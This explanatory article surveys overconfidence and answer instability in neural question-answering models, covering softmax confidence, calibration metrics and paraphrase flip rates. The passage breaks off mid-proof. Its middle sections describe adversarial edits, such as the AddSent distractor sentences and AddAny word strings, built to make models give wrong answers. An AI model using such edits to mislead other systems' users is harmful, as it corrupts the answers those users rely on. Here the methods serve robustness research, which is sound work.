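# Overconfidence in neural question answering, and model confidence as a baseline for predicting changed answers

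## What does a question-answering model's confidence measure?

A question-answering model is a neural network that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually with a confidence score from 0 to 1. People and other programs read this score as the chance that the answer is right, but it tends to be too high. It is often high even when the model's answer would change after a small edit that leaves the correct answer the same, such as adding a sentence to the passage, rewording the question or reordering the options. Low confidence might still help predict such changes, and *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) uses confidence as a baseline for predicting them. How well this baseline should work depends on what the score measures, and models compute it in several different ways.

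Most of the research uses one of three settings. In span selection, the model receives a passage and marks the stretch of text that answers the question. The standard dataset for this is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. In a typical item, shown in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2020), the passage describes Maria Skłodowska-Curie as the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, the question asks what she was the first female recipient of, and the model should mark "Nobel Prize". In multiple choice, the model picks from a list of options. In free-form answering, a language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without being limited to the text of a passage or a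 list of options.

### From scores to probabilities

The network first gives every candidate a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of candidate $k$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take the largest of these as the model's confidence, and most later work does the same. Without further adjustment it is the model's raw confidence. A close relative is the margin, which *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defines as the difference between the largest and second-largest probability, here 0.420.

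Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, even when every candidate is wrong, so a high value means only that one candidate scored well above the others. Confidence also depends on how far apart the scores are. Doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867.

Span selection uses two softmaxes, one for the start of the span and one for the end. *BERT* (2018), the language network behind many of these systems, learns a start vector and an end vector. The dot product of the start vector with a word's internal representation gives that word's score as a possible start, and a softmax over the whole passage turns these scores into probabilities. End probabilities are computed the same way, using the end vector. Two earlier designs, *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) and *QANet* (2018), choose the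 span with the largest product of start and end probability, provided the end does not come before the start. If the best start has probability 0.9 and the best end 0.8, the span gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. BERT adds the two scores instead, which picks the same span because each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Suppose two candidate answers each get half of the start probability and half of the end probability. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each candidate a confidence of 0.25, rather than the 0.5 one might expect, because the other half goes to combinations that start in one candidate and end in the other.

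Wu and colleagues used a different formula, based on entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. For a passage of $n$ words, the entropy of the start distribution is $-\sum_i s_i \log s_i$, and dividing by $\log n$ puts it between 0 (all the probability on one word) and 1 (an equal share for every word). Writing $H_n$ for this normalised entropy, and $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ for the start and end distributions, confidence is

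$$1 - \frac{H_n(\mathbf{s}) + H_n(\mathbf{e})}{2}.$$

For a 100-word passage with a probability of 0.9 on the best start, 0.8 on the best end, and the rest spread evenly, the formula gives 0.76, close to the product's 0.72. But for the two equal candidates it gives 0.85, compared with the product's 0.25, because a distribution concentrated on two words out of a hundred is still narrow. A reader therefore needs to know which formula a paper used before concluding from a confidence of 0.85 that the answer had no close rival.

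The software that Wu and colleagues used for BERT reported only the probabilities of the chosen start and end words, so they assumed the remaining probability was spread evenly over the other words. An even spread has the highest possible entropy, which lowers BERT's measured confidence. They found BERT less confident in its errors than the other model they tested, and some of that difference may come from this assumption.

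### What a language model offers instead

For multiple-choice questions, a language model's confidence can still come from a softmax over the candidates. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) have the model generate a single token, take the probabilities of the option letters, and rescale them to sum to 1. Free-form answers have no list of candidates, so researchers use three substitutes.

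One measure of confidence is token probability. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct for this with the geometric mean. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. They also found that an answer's token probability depends heavily on the text before it. They kept the answers of five open models on four datasets fixed and measured each answer's token probability in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

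Another substitute is agreement. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 50 samples per question, so 40 samples with option B would give an agreement of 0.8. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) scores each sampled answer by the share of the other samples that agree with it. Neither method uses the correct answer. The lowest possible agreement depends on the task. With four options, it is about a quarter, even if the model picks at random. Researchers must first group free-form answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy measures the spread of samples over these groups, and high entropy indicates low confidence.

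The last is stated confidence, the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. For multiple choice, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a probability for every option and rescales the probabilities if they do not sum to 1. Stated confidence is practical because it does not require access to token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026).

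A model's stated confidence can be only weakly related to the probability it assigns to its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Across individual questions, the probability of the chosen option and the model's own confidence rating from 0 to 10 had an average correlation of 0.135, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation was low partly because many models, especially those tuned to follow instructions, put nearly all their ratings close to the top of the scale, so the ratings varied too little to track differences in probability. Prompts with criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks raised the ratings and weakened the correlation further.

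Stated confidence and token confidence can differ in level as much as in ranking. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, where the models got 16% to 29% right. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. On four easier benchmarks the results were mixed, and stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token confidence. The large gap was found in small models on questions they mostly got wrong, so it may not hold for language models in general.

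Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence through Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and found that a representation of confidence forms right after the answer, before any request for a rating. This representation explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, and they interpreted it as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. Kumaran's later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), casts doubt on that interpretation. In it, models answered questions and rated their answers, then, in a separate step, either submitted the answer to a user or replied "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part that stated confidence shares with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close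 to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result in a model from the Qwen family, where the internal direction that encodes stated confidence is almost perpendicular to the one that encodes accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy.

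The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ now counts all the answers. The ten answers above fill a single bin, so the ECE is 0.30. Now add ten answers at 55% confidence, of which seven are correct. That bin errs by 15 points in the other direction, and the ECE becomes half of 0.30 plus half of 0.15, or 0.225. Average confidence over all twenty answers is 72.5% and accuracy 65%, so the overconfidence is only 7.5 points. A large ECE does not by itself show that a model is overconfident. It can also reflect how someone computed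 the confidence: Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the decision whether to rescale the option-letter probabilities moved their ECE values by 0.149 on average.

Discrimination is a separate property: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. The standard measure is the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. In the first example all ten answers have the same confidence, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. If the six right answers instead had confidence 0.95 and the four wrong ones 0.825, the average confidence would still be 0.90 and the model would still be overconfident by 30 points, but the AUC would be 1.

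Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that assigns 0.5 to every answer in a population where half the answers are right. Its ECE was 0.00 and its AUC was 0.50. A correction that lowers every confidence but keeps their order can repair calibration without changing the AUC. A paper that reports success with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before the softmax, may therefore have improved calibration without improving the AUC.

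In Kumaran's tests on multiple-choice questions, token probability mostly separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. Kim and Kang found that the better method depended on the prompt used to measure token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.702 in their experiments, while token probability scored 0.568 when they read it after the bare question and 0.757 when they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer. Some papers don't report which prompt they used.

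An AUC can measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or how well they separate answers that change after an edit from answers that do not. The same scores can produce quite different AUCs in the two cases.

### Right, calibrated, stable

It helps to distinguish whether an answer is right, whether the model's confidence matches how often such answers are right, and whether the answer will stay the same after an edit.

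An answer can be right but easily changed. In an invented example, a passage states that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931, and a model asked when the bridge opened answers 1931 with confidence 0.95. When someone appends the sentence "The Harlow Tunnel opened in 1958", the model's answer changes to 1958. An answer can also be wrong but stable. For example, a language model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia and give the same answer to ten rewordings of the question.

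Calibration does not settle the third question either. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Editing each passage might then overturn all of the right answers or none of them. The calibration measured beforehand would be the same in both cases because it describes only the unedited questions.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures stability by asking a model several paraphrases of a question, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculating the share of paraphrases that receive the most common answer. This measures how often the model agrees with itself, regardless of whether its answers are correct.

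Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Question, Different Answers* how much instability an accuracy figure can hide. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and ran 13 models on them, again without randomness. Human annotators agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, yet on up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. For example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, got 52.3% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original form and 52.7% by majority over the paraphrases. The verdict had changed on 16.5% of the questions, but gains and losses almost cancelled out. These figures undercount flips, meaning changes in the answer itself, because on the factual benchmarks a switch from one wrong answer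 to another leaves the verdict at "incorrect".

Ding's results show stable errors. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, had lower agreement and was slightly more accurate. The 53 participants who collected the data each wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples correct. Many of these errors therefore persisted across different prompts as well as repeated samples.

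## Which small edits change an answer the model was confident in?

In 2017 the best reading-comprehension system had an F1 score of 84.7 on SQuAD, against 91.2 for people. F1 measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed that adding one sentence to a passage could overturn many of the correct answers. One of their passages says John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a model answered "John Elway". After they appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, it answered "Jeff Dean".

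### A sentence added to the passage

Their procedure, AddSent, builds such a distractor in four steps. The example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
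2. **Invent a fake answer of the same type.** The program has one stock answer for each of 26 types, such as people or dates. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people fix it.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

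The program then appends each approved sentence to the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. This test is called adversarial SQuAD. A milder version, AddOneSent, appends one of the approved sentences at random, without running the model.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent, which adds a distractor sentence to the passage, cut the average F1 of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Long questions were more vulnerable than short ones. AddSent may change only a word or two of the question to build the distractor, so a distractor built from a long question still shares many words with it, and matching words is a shortcut that usually works on ordinary SQuAD passages.

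Human F1 also fell on AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions, so a careless mistake on any one of them counts. On AddOneSent, human F1 was 89.2. Only 27.3% of the new human errors on AddSent came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the distractors that had fooled one model and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question.

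These scores do not show how confident the models were in the answers that became wrong, but another of Jia and Liang's attacks, AddAny, gives indirect evidence. It appends ten words, which need not make sense, and swaps them one at a time to lower the expected F1, computed from the model's output probabilities. Average F1 across four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. So few answers stayed correct that high confidence cannot have protected many. The word strings were less effective against models they were not built for, so the result applies to an attacker who can query the target model many times.

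*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) later combined a distractor with changes to the sentence that holds the answer. Its program finds the words this sentence shares with the question, hides each in turn, and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Starting with the words that caused the largest falls, it substitutes synonyms, such as "looked into" for "investigated". It then appends a copy of the original sentence with the shared words intact but different names and a different answer. The attack was more effective than earlier methods against three models on five datasets.

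### Characters, words and paraphrases

Wu and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of edit on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and recorded the models' errors and confidence. They left the answer itself unchanged in every case.

- **Character edits** replaced a quarter of the characters in the passage with others that look identical on screen but have different computer codes.
- **Word edits** replaced a quarter of the words with their nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. "Microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops".
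- **Paraphrases** came from a translation system, which reworded only the sentences that did not contain the answer.

Word edits produced the most high-confidence errors, at least in models trained on both clean and edited text. In models trained only on clean text, character edits caused the most errors overall, followed by word edits and then paraphrases. But character edits also made these models the least certain, presumably because they turned familiar words into unknown ones. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021), the published version of this work, reports the finding about word edits without limiting it to models trained on edited text, and notes that conclusions about model behaviour depend on the dataset.

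Some of those confident errors may have occurred because the edit changed the passage's meaning. In a human check of 100 edited passages, readers could not tell the character-edited text from the original, but word edits preserved the meaning in only 65% of cases and paraphrases in 83%. The errors also show only that the model was confident in the wrong answer after the edit. It may not have been confident in the right answer before.

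Ordinary paraphrasing lowered performance only slightly, so Wu and colleagues also tried a targeted version. They removed each word of a passage in turn and checked how the model's answer and confidence changed. They counted a word as important if removing it lowered confidence in a correct answer or raised confidence in a wrong one. They then had the paraphrasing system reword the passage without the five most important words. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, this cut F1 from 89.96 to 84.55.

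Their own example suggests that part of this drop came from damaged passages. The question asks who led the Broncos with 105 receptions, and the model's answer changes from Demaryius Thomas to Emmanuel Sanders. But the paraphrase omits "105 receptions" and says that Thomas "was leading a team of 1,304 yards". Sanders is still wrong, but the text no longer states the right answer.

### Edits that were not meant to mislead

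Passages can also change without an attacker editing them. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026) replaced passages in question-answering datasets with later revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. It kept a revision only if the accepted answers to at least one question still appeared in it. The effect on SQuAD was small, with F1 falling by at most about 3% of its original value across 16 BERT-style models.

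They then collected the questions on which these older models had failed and gave them to larger language models, whose accuracy fell by between 4.4% and 28.28% in relative terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 93.2% to 85.9% on one of the two collections. Falcon-7B, a weak model, had the largest relative drop, from 32.8% to 23.5%. Because the collections contain only cases that other models had already failed, these figures are weak evidence of how often a routine Wikipedia edit changes an answer, but they do show that different kinds of model tend to fail on the same edits.

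The location of an edit mattered more than its purpose or size, neither of which predicted failure. Copy-editing could cause errors, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the right answer. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of cases where at least one model went from right to wrong, compared with 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right. Annotators could still answer the question in 86% of the 210 right-to-wrong cases they checked. Most of the other 29 were questions with no answer in the passage, which people might have got wrong with the original text too.

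Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, instead edited the prompts in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

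| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing changes hurt every model, while padding hurt mainly open models. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, though when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average drop under three of the most harmful word-level edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Paraphrases had little effect on most models, but GPT-4o wrote them, and its standardised wording may have made some questions easier.

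The edits rarely damaged the questions. An AI judge rated samples of every kind of edit, and three experts also labelled samples of the four kinds most likely to change a question's meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the information needed for the answer.

Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

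$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{between wordings of one question}}$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ the wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten wordings and another in five of ten. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the variance between wordings 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. In the real data it accounted for about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some of the variation may have been random.

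### How to count flips

Because lost and gained answers can cancel out in an accuracy figure, Faghih and colleagues define three measures of the changes themselves:

- The **mismatch rate** is the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. For factual questions, the verdict can be correct, incorrect or not attempted.
- The **directional flip rate** treats losses and gains separately. For losses, it is the share of originally correct questions that are no longer correct by majority, $P(\neg A_{\text{para}} \mid A_{\text{orig}})$. For gains, it is the share of the other questions that become correct, $P(A_{\text{para}} \mid \neg A_{\text{orig}})$.
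- The **non-determinism rate** is the share of questions that receive at least two different verdicts across their wordings.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why the choice matters. The model got 38.3% of 1,040 questions right in their original wording, or about 398. By majority over the paraphrases, it was no longer correct on 11.3% of these (about 45 questions) but became correct on 7.2% of the rest (about 46). Accuracy was almost unchanged at 38.4%, although about 91 questions had gained or lost a correct answer. The majority also hides occasional failures. At least one wording received a different verdict for 33.9% of the questions GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly. It was right on every wording for only 25.0% of all the questions.

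GPT-4o did worse on the same measures. It lost 31.9% of its correct answers by majority, and 60.4% received mixed verdicts. Some of these changes were probably refusals to guess, since the share of questions it did not attempt rose from 55.8% to 63.6% across the paraphrases.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, use a single flip rate that adds both directions together:

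$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

Some edits to logic puzzles, such as changing "to the right of" to "to the left of", change the meaning of a premise but not the final answer, which a solver confirmed. The model therefore has to redo the reasoning to reach the same answer. After one such edit, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, rose from 81.2% to 82.1%, and its flip rate was 16.2%.

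*perturber* (2026) lists twelve questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, on which a right answer turned wrong after an edit that a user could make by accident. The answer options stayed identical, and a separate language model judged the two versions of each question equivalent. The twelve were chosen as examples of this change, so they don't show how often it happens.

### The newest models

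Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models from late 2026 on simple tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model tried every prompt six times. The main score is the chance that a model succeeds four times out of four on all four versions. For a prompt that the model got right on $c$ of its six tries, the chance of four successes is

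$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A single failure in six tries lowers this from 1 to one third, and the family's score is the product over its four prompts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% and 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. The test is deliberately hard, since the researchers selected prompts that earlier models had failed. More than half of the prompts include an image, and problems seeing the image accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

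Small changes to a task therefore still matter for the newest models, but this test does not isolate their effect. Some versions of a task have a different correct answer, so failing one of them is not always a flip. About half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, even without an edit. A study that samples answers at random and runs each version once would count some of this variation as flips caused by the edit. Faghih and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random token sampling.

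The other half came from prompts that a model failed every time. Usually only one version in a family caused failures. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 failed tries. People took only the original version of each task and were right 90.8% of the time.

### Keeping an answer that should have changed

A model that ignored every edit would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be wrong whenever an edit changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang call this overstability, in contrast to oversensitivity, where a model reacts to changes that make no difference. They attribute the AddSent errors to overstability. The model overlooks the words that differ and treats a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as if it were about ABC's domestic distribution. Overstability can therefore cause unwarranted answer changes as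 well as missed ones.

Thatikonda and colleagues made single edits that changed the correct answer to a logic problem, recomputed that answer with a solver, and counted how often each model still gave the old one. On FOLIO, Qwen 3 4B did so in 15.9% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 27.5% and Llama 3 8B in 42.0%. On a set of ordering puzzles, the rate ranged from 3.4% to 24.0% across seven models. Edits that changed the answer lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO by 23.3 points, while edits that preserved the answer raised it by 3.6 points.

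This pattern could mean that the models had memorised the original problems or relied on familiar patterns, but chance could explain part of it. FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that reasons badly about the edited problem and picks a wrong answer at random will pick the old one half the time.

Such coincidences are less likely in programming tasks. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) had six leading models of the time write code for slightly altered tasks, then ran the code on the tests for the original task. Code that still passed had solved the original task. When the edit changed one quantifier, a word such as "all" or "any", only 54% of the programs reflected the change. Models tuned for reasoning reacted less often than their ordinary counterparts.

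*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test that keeps the answer options fixed but minimally rewrites the question so that a neighbouring option becomes correct. A model passes only if it switches to the new option.

The newest models still make this mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the changed detail. One example is giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been altered. The percentage is approximate because an AI judge assigned these labels and people only spot-checked them.

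## Why are the models so confident?

Overconfidence and easily overturned answers are separate problems with partly separate causes. The training loss raises confidence whether or not an edit could overturn the answer, and in language models, later training on human preferences or graded answers can do the same. Shortcuts explain how a small edit can overturn a high-confidence answer. The softmax contributes to both problems because it scores each candidate answer only relative to the others already present. A theorem about inputs far from the training data is also relevant, but it applies only loosely to text.

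### The training loss rewards ever larger margins

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With two candidates, $p$ depends only on the margin $m$, which here means the correct answer's score minus the other candidate's score, before the softmax:

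$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log\bigl(1+e^{-m}\bigr).$$

A margin of 3 gives the correct answer 95.3% confidence and a loss of 0.049, while a margin of 6 gives it 99.75% confidence and a loss of 0.0025. The model picks the right answer in both cases, but doubling the margin removes about 95% of the loss. The loss would reach zero only at an infinite margin, so training can always lower it a little further by raising confidence.

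This would do no harm if the model did as well on new questions as on the training set. Suppose instead that it gets every training question right but only 90% of new ones, always with the same margin $m$ between its two candidates. When it is wrong, the correct answer trails by $m$, and the loss is about 3.05 for a margin of 3 and 6.00 for a margin of 6. The average loss on new questions is 0.35 at a margin of 3 and 0.60 at a margin of 6. The larger margin therefore raises the loss on new questions even though it lowers the training loss. The best margin for the new questions is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

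Guo and colleagues saw this divergence in image networks in 2017. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, the loss on test pictures got worse while the share it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. On the same pictures, a standard 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and so were networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They reasoned that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. They said they could not claim causality.

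Later models did not all follow the pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, and that architecture mattered more than the earlier trend suggested. For text, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that BERT and its successor RoBERTa were calibrated on test data resembling the training data, without any adjustment. The tasks were inference between sentences, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, so the result may not hold for span selection.

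One explanation for the difference is when people stop training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that people who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the test loss rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises. Ye and colleagues trained their RoBERTa system for SQuAD with only four passes through the training questions, compared with hundreds of passes in Guo's image experiments, so its margins probably had less time to grow.

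Inflated margins also do not explain why edits change a model's answer. Doubling every score raises the confidence but keeps the ranking the same, so a distractor that ranks first with the doubled scores would also have ranked first with the original ones.

### The softmax compares only the candidates present

The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 2 and −1 give the first candidate a probability of 95.3%, as do scores of −5 and −8. The better of two bad candidates can therefore get as much confidence as a good answer.

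Adding a "no answer" option changes this. If it scores 0 and the candidates score −5 and −8, the softmax gives it 99.3% of the probability, and the better candidate falls from 95.3% to 0.7%. But the option helps only if the network has learned when to score it highly, which requires training examples of questions without an answer. The original SQuAD had none, because every question had its answer in the passage.

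Language models can in principle always decline to answer, because their vocabulary contains the words for "I don't know". On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1, which can unintentionally remove that possibility. Suppose a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and puts the other 0.96 on tokens that would begin some different reply. Rescaling turns the 0.02 into a confidence of 0.5.

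A model's confidence on the original passage reflects how far its answer scores ahead of the other candidates in that passage. Adding a distractor to the passage introduces a candidate that was not there when the model computed its confidence, so 99% confidence is a poor predictor of whether the new candidate will score higher.

### Shortcuts leave part of the question out of the score

A model's score for a newly added candidate answer depends on which parts of the question the model responds to. Take an invented question, "Which composer came from Lindau and died in Bremen?" The passage mentions Anna Keller, a composer from Lindau who died in Bremen, and Otto Brandt, a critic from somewhere else. One model gives 6 points for being a composer from Lindau and ignores the place of death. Another gives 3 points for being a composer from Lindau and 3 for dying in Bremen. If someone adds the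 sentence "The composer Paul Roth came from Lindau and died in Graz," the first model gives Roth 6 points, the same as Keller, and the second gives Roth 3 and Keller 6.

| Candidate | Score from the first part only | Score from both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller (correct) | 6 | 6 |
| Otto Brandt | 0 | 0 |
| Paul Roth (added) | 6 | 3 |

Before the addition, both models choose Keller with 99.75% confidence. Afterwards, the model that uses both parts still gives her 95%. The model with the shortcut gives Keller and Roth 49.9% each, and any small advantage decides between them. If Roth gets one extra point because his sentence resembles the wording of the question, the shortcut model switches to him with 73% confidence. The same extra point leaves the other model at 88% for Keller. (A real network rereads the whole passage, so the added sentence could change Keller's score too.)

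Neither the original confidence nor the training loss distinguishes the two models, as long as the training passages rarely contain a second composer from Lindau. Both scoring rules give the right answer with the same margin, so training does not favor the one that uses the whole question. The shortcut model could even be perfectly calibrated on ordinary passages, if its shortcut works there as often as its confidence implies. AddSent distractors exploit the shortcut by matching most of a question's words but not all of its conditions. Shortcuts therefore explain fragility better than they explain overconfidence in general.

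Ye and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Asked whether two films are both documentaries, a RoBERTa model correctly answered "yes". It still answered "yes" when they changed "documentary" to "romance" for the first film, for the second, and for both. The model therefore did not reach its first answer by comparing the two films' genres, and its confidence in that answer could not have reflected such a comparison.

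Other distractors match only part of a question. For example, one question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of Danish goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The added sentence states that the IFFHS voted Michael Jordan the best NBA player that year. The organization, the vote and the year all match the question, so a model must also identify Schmeichel's father to have a basis for rejecting the distractor.

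### Inputs far from the training data

Unfamiliar input can make a neural network more confident. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every candidate's score is a linear function of the input.

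The proof follows an input $x$ as it is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on the scores change in straight lines, and unless two of the lines have the same slope, the gaps between them keep growing. For almost every $x$ there is therefore a class $k$ with

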